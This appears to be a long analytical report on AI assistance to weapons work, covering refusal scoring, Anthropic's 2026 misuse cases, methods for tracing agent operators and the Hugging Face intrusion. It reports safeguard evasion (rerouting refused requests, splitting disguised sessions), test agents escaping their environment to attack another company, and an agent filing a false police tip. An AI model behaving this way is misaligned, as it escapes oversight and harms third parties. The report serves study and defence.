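A model may refuse a task it is able to do, so its test score depends partly on how researchers count refusals. Suppose a model refuses half of the test questions and answers 80% of the others correctly. It scores 40% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if researchers leave them out. The 40% score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while the 80% score is closer to what the model can do, though it may be too high if the model answered the easier questions.

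The main studies handled refusals differently. RAND counted them as failures, which lowered the scores of several closed models, particularly on the riskier scenarios. ABC-Bench corrected its averages for refusals and marked the results that were based on few answers. A reader who compared the two studies without noticing this difference would think the models had changed more than they had. Active Site avoided much of the problem by using models without safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain its weak result.

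A refusal is also weak evidence of how dangerous the task was. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how agents respond to biological requests, traces most refusals to filters run by the model's provider. The pattern suggested that these filters reacted to signs of a sensitive subject in the request rather than analysing the task's risk. When the filters let a request through, agents sometimes recognised deeper hazards.

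Refusals seem to have been less of an obstacle for the novices in the computer study. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if they had said they had no difficulty, and the models were from 2025. Still, a low score caused by refusals doesn't show the limit of what an attacker could get. In the RAND study, the open-weight models seldom refused, and they did about as well as the closed ones on the plain questions.

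### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tasks

Almost all of this evidence is about biology. AISI also tests chemistry, but its published results come mainly from written questions. Models outperform chemists with doctorates on some of these, including questions about failed experiments. The experts scored 38% on those. There is no public chemical equivalent of the Active Site trial, so nobody outside government or the companies can say whether better answers help novices work more successfully.

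Agents with the right equipment can do some of the physical work in legitimate chemistry. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to automated laboratory equipment, and ChemCrow, which gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses. However, experts had designed ChemCrow's workflow, and neither project tested how much AI helps an untrained person. The review also cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials. In January 2026, its researchers revised their claims about what it had made, which shows that an automated system can run smoothly and still leave doubt about what it produced.

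Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in tests where its models operated a computer, they had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This finding is more about the models' willingness to assist than their ability. Results from biology may also be most misleading when applied to chemistry. If Danzig was right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe more easily than a biologist can, the gap between a good written plan and a successful experiment could be smaller in chemistry. This is a reason to run chemical trials rather than assume their results.

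The main public studies contain no controlled trial for radiological or nuclear weapons. A test on a computer would be a poor guide to nuclear weapons anyway, because it would leave out the need for fissile material. It might be more informative about the planning and engineering that a state programme needs, but that would mean testing experts on sensitive work. The METR article predicts that trials of how AI helps expert teams with new CBRN designs will be substantially harder to run than the novice trial and will require closer oversight. Governments may have done some of this testing in secret, but if so, the results can't inform the public debate.

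## What is known of real attempts to use agents for weapons work

Controlled tests can show what people achieve with AI, but not whether anyone is trying to build a weapon with it. The main public evidence on real attempts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse of Claude that the company says it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of the report concerns hacking, surveillance, propaganda and fraud, but it also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development and six cases involving conventional weapons.

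None of these cases shows a team of agents working on a CBRN weapon. The biology cases involve scientists whose purpose is unclear, and the best example of agents working as a team comes from a group developing missiles.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic describes the people in the biology cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, along with many technical details, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. According to NBC News, as quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in each case that the researchers had links to a government or military in a country where it doesn't allow Claude, or had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both.

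In May 2026, an automated filter that Anthropic runs on biology requests blocked someone seeking help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter a virus in ways that could make it more harmful. Such work can lead to better vaccines, and the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do it at a military research institute.

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Claude isn't available. It banned the accounts and informed governments and other affected AI companies, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' models, which refused less often. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit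 later documents from the same virus research, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus that could cause a pandemic. Claude helped to plan the study, analyse data, decide which experiments to do first and edit the write-up. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company calls the help those models gave "primarily clerical". That is an odd term for help with planning a study, although weak models may not have done it well. The plan was at an early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had physical access to relevant samples.

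In the quickest case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the main hypothesis, experiments, statistics and contingency plans. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the filter didn't trigger, though the same knowledge could help make a virus more harmful.

A scientist would normally need far longer than an hour to write such an application. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the science was good or whether anyone funded it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also produced reasonable hypotheses, but experts rejected the research that followed.

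The last two researchers worked mainly on toxins, some of which have medical uses. One built a catalogue of natural toxins and software for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some molecules vaguely in progress reports. This could be a sign of weapons work, but scientists also hide details from rivals. Both researchers worked largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

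*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and several other news reports are only partly right that these efforts were "blocked". The filter stopped the original request in one case and confined the work to weaker models in another. In the other three, Claude gave the help and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from a country where it isn't available, not for weapons work.

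The cases don't involve novices or terrorist groups, which fits the view that the nearer danger comes from organisations that already have scientists and laboratories. But they are poor evidence of how much AI could add to such an organisation's abilities. A trained virologist who gets help with a grant application saves time, which may matter to a large programme, but could have written it alone. Anthropic doesn't describe teams of agents in these cases, and a chatbot could have given much of the help.

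### Customers behind a reseller

The account that produced the one-hour grant application belonged to a reseller, which opens accounts with an AI company and uses them to pass on its own customers' requests. This reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Tracing the account would therefore lead to the reseller rather than to the person who wanted the grant.

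Resellers also make it harder to judge what a customer was trying to do. Anthropic treats attempts to get round its regional restrictions as one of the warning signs in these cases. But a scientist in a country where Claude isn't available has to get round the restriction to use it, whether the research is for a vaccine or a weapon.

Some people may use Claude without knowing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that one affected user had suspected links to the Chinese military and was working on surveillance.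 Moonshot declined to comment.

A hidden location is therefore weak evidence of a hostile purpose. An instruction to obscure the research topic is stronger evidence, because an ordinary scientist has less need to give one. The platform that redirected refused requests is harder to interpret, because its developer built that feature to keep scientists happy as customers, and the scientists may have known little about how it worked.

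### The missile cell in Yemen

The clearest case of agents working as a team involves conventional weapons. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and other missile designs. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. They ran several instances of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research, and a third to review the code.

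Anthropic doesn't name the group, but McPhillips and Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, both take it to be the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through because the members disguised the software's purpose and spread the work over separate sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, they asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the bans may only have slowed it down.

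Anthropic doesn't report what went wrong in the failed test, so it isn't much evidence about the quality of the agents' code. The test also can't show how much time the agents saved, because there is no similar group without AI to compare the cell with.

In all four cases where people used Claude to develop weapons, the agents replaced programmers, but Anthropic found that the users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* offers some independent support for this. The organisation's investigators documented more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and found a continuing supply of Iranian material to the Houthis. If the cell was Houthi, it had access to this supply of parts, which no AI system could have provided.

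A ballistic missile can carry an unconventional warhead, but Anthropic reports no sign that the cell wanted one, so this is not a CBRN case. It does show that an armed group can organise agents into a small engineering team without much difficulty, and may keep trying after many refusals. A group with a chemical or biological programme could use agents in the same way for literature searches and data analysis.

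That might not bring such a group any closer to a weapon, because biological experiments give slower and less clear feedback than simulations and test flights. The Yemeni cell used agents for software, which suits them well, and still seems to have failed when it moved from the computer to a physical test.

A Russian case in the same report is more relevant to materials, which sceptics consider a bigger obstacle than software. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude and agents that control a web browser to find suppliers, compare prices and write to sellers about goods with both civilian and military uses. The messages concealed who would receive the goods. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request looks routine.

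The agents took over clerical work, but a seller still had to agree to supply the goods. If people used the same methods to buy chemical or biological materials, much would depend on how carefully suppliers check their customers.

### How far one company's cases can be trusted

Anthropic chose which cases to publish and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how common such activity is. The company gives one rough indication from a search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips describes all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says only that "some" had notable potential for misuse, without giving a number.

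The search also had no comparison group, because Anthropic looked only at institutions it already distrusted. A university laboratory in Europe or the United States that studies the same viruses might have very similar conversations with Claude, and nobody would call them a warning sign. Without knowing how often ordinary research looks like this, a reader can't tell how suspicious the five cases are.

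Anthropic's reasoning about intent makes this problem worse. The company argues that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people, while a capable state programme would make its work look legitimate. The scientists might not know the real purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science. This history is a good reason to take harmless-looking work seriously. But it also means that investigators can't use a provider's logs to rule out weapons work, because innocent research and well-disguised weapons research would produce the same records. Evidence about intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as inspectors, defectors or intercepted orders.

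The record could also understate the threat. Anthropic can't see what the platform's customers asked other companies' models after Claude refused, and no company can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. None of the weapons cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' safeguards may have kept such users away, or Anthropic may have failed to detect them. Either way, the cases don't show how much help the strongest models could give.

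Anthropic had its own interests in publishing the report. Ortutay notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it reason to look both powerful and responsible. The biology cases also support Anthropic's preferred policy of reserving advanced biological capabilities for vetted users. But much of what it disclosed is embarrassing. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably not have revealed that a banned operator returned within days, or that Claude wrote code to send requests to less cautious models.

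Outsiders can check some of the report's hacking and fraud claims more easily than its biology claims. For several hacking and fraud cases, Anthropic published technical traces that security companies can look for in their own records. It also notes that Microsoft had separately described a method used in one Russian espionage campaign. Anthropic published no such traces for the biology cases. Its reasons for withholding details are sensible, but readers have little to examine besides its own account.

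### Reviewers and critics

Two outside specialists who read the report before its release found it alarming. Volz quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

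Both specialists went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the work planned at the military institute: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Weber may be drawing on long experience of state weapons programmes, and says that Russia, China and North Korea still have them. But a country with a secret weapons programme can also employ many virologists who have nothing to do with it. Volz writes that the two specialists reviewed the report, but does not say they saw the conversations behind it. Their agreement therefore adds expert judgement but no independent check of the facts.

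Some coverage omitted the uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes researchers who used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed.

Critics object that nobody can verify the company's account. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that journalists repeat it without asking questions. Combs also mentions a broader accusation that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their products are.

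An anonymous post is weak evidence, but specialists had made a similar complaint before. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code to carry out a largely automated attack. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers doubted that agents could do this and found the claims hard to evaluate because they lacked detail. They also pointed out that only a few of the dozens of attempted attacks had succeeded. Their doubts about agents' abilities look weaker now that agents have improved so much, but the complaint about missing detail applies even more strongly to the biology cases.

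Some biologists think Anthropic exaggerates the danger in general. A June 2026 guest post on the Cremieux blog, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, argues that the company misunderstands how biology advances and that imagined catastrophes are no basis for restricting research. It calls for decisions based on "actual empirical data and careful study". The September report partly meets that demand because it describes real users, but independent researchers can't study the data.

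The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Anthropic concludes that scientists connected with "state actors of concern" want to use Claude for dual-use research and routinely get around its controls. Its evidence is fairly good, because a provider can see the requests, the accounts and the attempts to avoid its filters. It explicitly does not conclude that Claude is helping to bring about an imminent biological threat. The critics' objection is most damaging to Weber's stronger claim that the users were weapons developers, which the published evidence can't establish. Independent specialists with confidential access to the conversations could determine how much Claude helped, though probably not what the scientists meant to do with that help.

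### Other companies and governments

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes its finding that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. According to the newspaper's sources, specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

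These users seem very different from the scientists in Anthropic's report. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. The published summaries don't show that anyone tried to make a weapon, and some users may have been curious or testing what ChatGPT would answer. Because they were using a chatbot, the investigation is evidence of interest among the general public, not of what agents can do.

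OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It told the newspaper that it reports cases it considers credible, real-world dangers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes a later post in which the company said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show whether any concerned CBRN weapons.

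OpenAI's recent threat reports deal with subjects other than weapons. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two propaganda campaigns that probably came from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers another. Google also published a threat tracker in 2026, but Anthropic describes it as covering attempts to copy the abilities of AI models. That these publications include no weapons cases doesn't mean the companies found none, because each company decides what to look for and what to disclose.

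Governments could fill some of the gaps. They and United Nations panels have exposed weapons programmes by studying captured hardware and public records. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the virus platform with government authorities, but neither Volz nor McPhillips quotes an official confirming the biology cases. A month after the report came out, the head of MI5 said that AI's potential for bioweapons had not yet been realised. His statement is compatible with Anthropic's account, which describes research that might support a weapon but not a finished weapon.

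For now, the public record depends largely on what companies volunteer. After the report appeared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, and he called on Congress to ban such uses of AI, according to Common Dreams. A ban wouldn't by itself require companies to publish what they find.

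## Tracing a harmful agent to the person or company running it

Anthropic could describe the missile cell and the virus researchers because it had logs of what they asked Claude to do. Most people who encounter a harmful agent don't have these logs. A supplier that receives a suspicious enquiry, or a company that finds an intruder on its network, can see what the agent did but not who is running it.

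People disagree about whether agents make their operators harder or easier to trace. Agents leave evidence scattered over many services, and skilled work no longer points to a skilled culprit. But most capable agents run on a hosted model, and the provider logs every call. Tracing an operator therefore depends a lot on whether anyone can bring the scattered evidence and the logs together in time.

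### Scattered evidence and detailed logs

Online services mostly identify people by their accounts, using records that tie each action to a password or a network address. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, explain that agents fit this system badly because an agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services, hand some of them to other agents, and act for more than one person. Investigators then have to work out which agent acted, on whose authority and through which tools, and each service has only part of that information.

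Investigators could once reasonably suspect a government when an operation needed rare expertise and a large staff. But Anthropic warns in its September 2026 misuse report that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible. In the hacking cases it describes, a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims. A year earlier, campaigns like these would have taken many skilled people.

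The same report shows how much other evidence remains. Anthropic linked one campaign to Russian state espionage because an operator spoke Russian, the targets included Ukrainian and European government bodies, and the methods matched public reporting on a known group. People who give the work to agents can also still make mistakes, as when a French-speaking criminal left the address of one of their own servers exposed.

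The provider's logs may also contain something close to a transcript of the agent's thinking, which no one keeps for a human hacker. Every call to the model includes the agent's instructions and earlier results, and the provider can store these with the time and the account.

### What the victim and the provider can each see

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why these logs seldom help a victim. The victim sees the agent's messages or attacks, the accounts it used and its network traffic, but these don't reliably show which company hosts the model, let alone which of its customers is responsible. The provider sees the calls to its model and the customer account that made them, but not what the agent then did in the outside world. Neither the victim nor the provider can link the agent's actions to that customer account on their own.

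One of their examples is a badly configured price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's data service with requests. That company has a record of the traffic, and the provider has a log of the agent's activity, but the log may look much like those of many other customers. If the company complains to the provider, it can't quickly show which log matches the traffic.

Human attackers cause the same difficulty, and Chocron and colleagues accept that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Investigators can already trace a single incident by combining platform records, payments and court orders. Chocron and colleagues argue for a new method because agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. They compare this with the reporting of software flaws, where the backlog at the US standards agency NIST grew in 2025 even though it processed nearly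 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any earlier year.

This argument is weaker for CBRN cases. Suspected weapons projects would be rare, and a government would probably assign many investigators to each one. Speed would still matter, because providers may keep logs for only a limited time and finding the operator before an attack is far more useful than finding them afterwards.

### Searching the logs for a marker

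Chocron and colleagues propose putting something distinctive in what the agent reads, then asking the provider to look for it. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, would do this for the victim.

1. The authority places a marker, such as a unique reference code, in a message or web page that the agent will read.
2. The agent passes what it has read to its model, so the marker enters the provider's logs beside an account.
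3. The authority notes when the agent read the marker and sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its own logs. It can warn or suspend a matching account, or return a ranked list of matches for investigation.

The authority never sees the conversations of unrelated customers, and ordinary operators don't have to register their agents or announce who they are.

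Placing the marker is easy if the agent answers messages or phone calls, because the authority can include it in a reply. If the agent chooses where to go, the authority has to predict its next stop and leave the marker there. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, which is better than accusing the wrong customer.

The simplest marker is a random code, which the provider can find with an ordinary text search. In the tests, this search found every code the researchers had put into a conversation or a test website's responses. Getting the code to the model is harder, since many agents shorten a web page before the model reads it. When another language model did the shortening, each of the best-performing visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

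Codes can also disappear by accident, for example when speech-recognition software mishears one during a phone call. The researchers therefore tested a second kind of marker, a combination of ordinary features. In conversations these were writing habits, and on web pages they included purpose, layout and style. A trained classifier looked for sessions with enough of the chosen features. With five features, it found 96.9% of the marked web pages and 96.4% of both the marked conversations and the marked sessions in a hacking exercise.

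These laboratory tests show that the method can work, but not how well it would work at a large provider. A language model wrote the conversations, the hacking agent worked on fifteen purpose-built puzzles, and the researchers did not search any provider's real customer logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have raised its score.

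### How often an innocent session would match

Finding the right session is only half of the task, because the search also has to leave innocent customers out. Suppose that a provider has a million sessions in the time window and the authority uses four markers, each of which appears by chance in 1% of sessions. If the markers are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't make another more likely, the expected number of false matches is:

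1,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.01

The authority would expect about one false match in a hundred such searches. With two markers instead of four, it would expect 100 per search, and with one marker, 10,000.

The expected number of false matches depends heavily on whether the markers are independent. If the four markers come in two pairs, and the markers in each pair always appear together, they narrow the search no more than two markers would, and the expected number rises from 0.01 to 100. Allowing for missing markers also raises it. If the markers are independent but the provider accepts any session with at least three of the four, so that the search still works when one is lost, it should expect about four false matches.

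Chocron and colleagues measured how often unmarked sessions matched instead of assuming independence, and the rates were much higher than in this example. At the settings that found about 96% or 97% of marked sessions, the search also matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. Among a million unmarked sessions, the lowest of these rates would produce 15,000 false matches and the highest 106,000.

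Stricter settings reduced the false matches to about 0.2% for conversations and web pages, but the search then missed more than a fifth of the marked items. At that rate, searching a million unmarked items would still produce about 2,000 false matches. The false-match figure for hacking sessions is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

A narrow time window greatly reduces the number of false matches. If only 1,000 sessions were active when the agent read the marker, a rate of 0.2% would produce about two false matches, few enough for a person to check. Chocron and colleagues treat the output as a list of candidates for review and advise providers to set the threshold according to how serious a mistake would be. In a weapons investigation, a false match could make an innocent virologist a suspect. A long random code would be far better evidence than a set of common features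 because it would almost never appear in another session.

Weapons work might also produce no victim whose report would start a search for the operator, because an agent that reads papers and runs design software may not bother anyone. The people most likely to notice are those it contacts, such as chemical suppliers, DNA manufacturers and commercial laboratories.

Police might not need to prepare a marker in advance. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough piece of text can serve as one if it is unique within the search window. An order number in a seller's ordinary reply might lead police to the account months later, if the agent read the reply and the provider still had the log. The Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's report used agents for this kind of correspondence, but nobody has tested the method on such a case.

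### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had not intended the agents to leave the test environment. Although no person was trying to hide the source, it took a week after the intrusion ended to discover who was responsible.

| July 2026 | What happened |
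|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind the agents. |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nobody yet connects this with Hugging Face. |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence and find the link. |
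| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's own AI agents analysed in hours rather than the usual days. But the company still could not tell which model had driven the attack, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight, so it didn't know whether any provider had logs to search.

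Tang and Saadé discuss the idea that defenders' agents could help with attribution, and this result only partly supports it. The agents were very useful for working out what had happened, but they could not supply records that only OpenAI had. Tang and Saadé also caution that researchers developed automated attribution tools mostly on past attacks led by people, so the tools are largely untested against campaigns run by agents.

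OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but did not know it concerned Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff investigating the alert of 19 July found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

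The shared credentials suggested that the companies might be looking at the same incident, and the other two matches made this much more likely. The case is a good example of the gap between victim and provider, which Chocron and colleagues use it to illustrate. A marker might have closed the gap sooner, but Hugging Face would have had to place it while the agents were still active and then send it to the right company. The server name also shows that a victim's records can contain a direct clue to the source.

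OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' behaviour. Staff traced it to the same type of evaluation and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have led to a quicker response. The logs were available throughout, but nobody could use them to identify anyone until someone had reason to compare them with events elsewhere.

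A victim can shut out an intruder without knowing who it is. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams connected. Attribution matters more for preventing further attacks and deciding who should pay for the damage.

At first, the public had only the companies' own accounts of what had happened. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the two disclosures as accounts of the same intrusion from opposite sides. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it.

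METR's review in August provided much of that corroboration. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that people had assumed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Working out which agent took each step is a large forensic job, but identifying the operator didn't require it because all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

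### Who answers for an agent that nobody told to attack

Identifying the company did not settle how much it was to blame. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue" or "autonomous". They argue that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour, instead of the test environment and managers' decisions, could end up building the company's defence for it.

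By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the incident. A public interest law group had also sued, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

Tang and Saadé see more legal uncertainty. Liability usually depends on what someone could foresee, what they authorised and what they controlled, and agents complicate all three. But regulators have shown little tolerance for companies that blame one another. Tang and Saadé cite the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which suggested that a large organisation can't escape responsibility by blaming the supplier of its technology.

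The Hugging Face case is simpler than most will be, because OpenAI developed the models, hosted them and ran the test. In a harder case, a small company might use another firm's model, connect it to a third firm's tools and make an honest mistake in the settings. Tracing the account would identify the small company, but a court might still find that one of the other firms had been careless.

### When the provider investigates first

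An investigation can also begin with the provider. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets worldwide. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the group automated 80% to 90% of the operation. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could trace the campaign from the group's accounts to the victims, without waiting for a victim to trace the agents.

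This is good evidence that agents expose their operators. Just Security points out that the group used Anthropic's software despite the risk of exposure. If a state-backed group accepts that risk to get a better model, less experienced attackers will probably accept it too.

But an account log alone isn't enough to show that a user works for a government. That takes other evidence, such as the choice of targets and any overlap with known operations. Even when a provider has the best records and reaches a conclusion quickly, outsiders may be unable to check it. Independent researchers made that complaint about this campaign.

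In a much smaller incident in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

In principle, this should have been about the easiest case to trace. Anthropic was running the agent and hosting the model, so it didn't need another company's records or a court order to find the source. It still took two months. Logs can make an investigation much shorter, but only once somebody notices a problem. The tip was one form on one website, which gave people less to notice than the espionage campaign's attacks on about thirty organisations.

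### Identifiers for agents

Services could ask agents for an identifier when they arrive, instead of searching for the operator afterwards. The identifier would work rather like a car's number plate, in that someone with the right authority could use it to look up who was responsible for the agent.

Tracing a complicated system would take more than a name. Tang and Saadé call for records of who authorised an agent, where it ran, how its configuration changed and which rules governed it. They compare these records with a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps people find the source of a fault. In a multi-agent system, the records would also have to show how authority passed from one agent to another, so investigators could trace an action back to the person who started the work.

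Identifiers would help most with accidents. If the false tip had carried one, the police could have seen that it came from an AI agent and contacted Anthropic. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI didn't expect its test agents to reach outside services, so it would have had little reason to give them an identifier for those services to read. To cover such cases, developers would have to label even agents they never mean to release.

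They would be much less useful against deliberate misuse, because an operator who intends harm has no reason to volunteer a name. A service could refuse unidentified agents, but most websites would lose legitimate visitors by doing so. Refusing them makes more sense for a company that sells hazardous materials or runs experiments for remote customers, because such a company already has good reason to know who its customers are.

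Requiring every agent to identify its operator everywhere would also reduce privacy, because websites could build a detailed picture of what people were researching. Chocron and colleagues designed their log search to avoid this constant disclosure. An operator stays anonymous to the services the agent visits unless an authorised body has grounds to ask.

Identifiers would let services resolve ordinary mistakes by emailing the operator. Services would then need to search logs only in the smaller number of cases where the agent had no identifier or the operator didn't answer.

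### When the account is not the answer

Even a perfect log search identifies only the account an agent used. In one of the criminal cases Anthropic describes, hackers stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A search of the logs would have led investigators to that company rather than the hackers.

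If the account belonged to a reseller, investigators would also need the reseller's own records, if it had kept any. The account is still a useful lead, whether it belongs to a reseller or to a company whose key was stolen. The company could look for the break-in, and a court could order the reseller to name its customers, at least if the reseller was in the court's country.

Tracing also depends on providers' cooperation. The method that Chocron and colleagues propose assumes an honest provider that keeps accurate logs and answers authorised requests. An authority that doesn't know which model an agent uses would have to ask many providers at once. If one refused, perhaps because its government told it to, investigators might be unable to trace an agent that used its model.

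The proposed log search can't cover self-hosted models, and this limit is harder to overcome. But not all use of open-weight models is untraceable, because many people run them through hosting companies, whose logs can be searched like any other provider's.

How much this matters depends on how many dangerous operators run their own models. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators usually prefer hosted models because they are more convenient and capable. They cite the November 2025 campaign and a lone hacker who used two companies' models to break into several Mexican government bodies. These examples show that some serious attackers use hosted models. They are weaker evidence that most do, because the attacks a provider can discover are the ones that pass through its systems.

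An organisation with some technical staff can run a capable model privately. Hugging Face did so while investigating the attack, after safety filters on hosted models blocked its analysis, and it valued keeping sensitive data on its own systems. RAND found that open-weight models also contain a good deal of knowledge about biological tools, so a state laboratory or a well-funded group could get some useful help without leaving a record at any AI company.

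That makes agent tracing most promising for accidents, for criminals who want the best available model and for individuals without much equipment. It is least promising for the organised programmes that worry many biosecurity specialists most. There, investigators would have to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as purchases, payments, deliveries and the people who took part.

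## Establishing who is behind a chemical or biological attack

An investigation into a chemical or biological attack starts with the victims and the weapon. Investigators must confirm that an attack happened, identify the substance, work out how it reached people, and find who made it, who released it and who gave the order. They did this long before AI agents existed, and most of their evidence doesn't depend on what software the attackers used.

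Physical samples, such as soil or fragments of a munition, can identify the substance and sometimes its source. Medical records help confirm what the victims were exposed to, and epidemiologists can estimate where a release happened from when and where people fell ill. Purchase and payment records may connect a person to equipment or materials. Witnesses and intelligence agencies can provide information that samples can't, such as who gave the order and why. Each kind of evidence has gaps, so investigators look for several kinds that agree.

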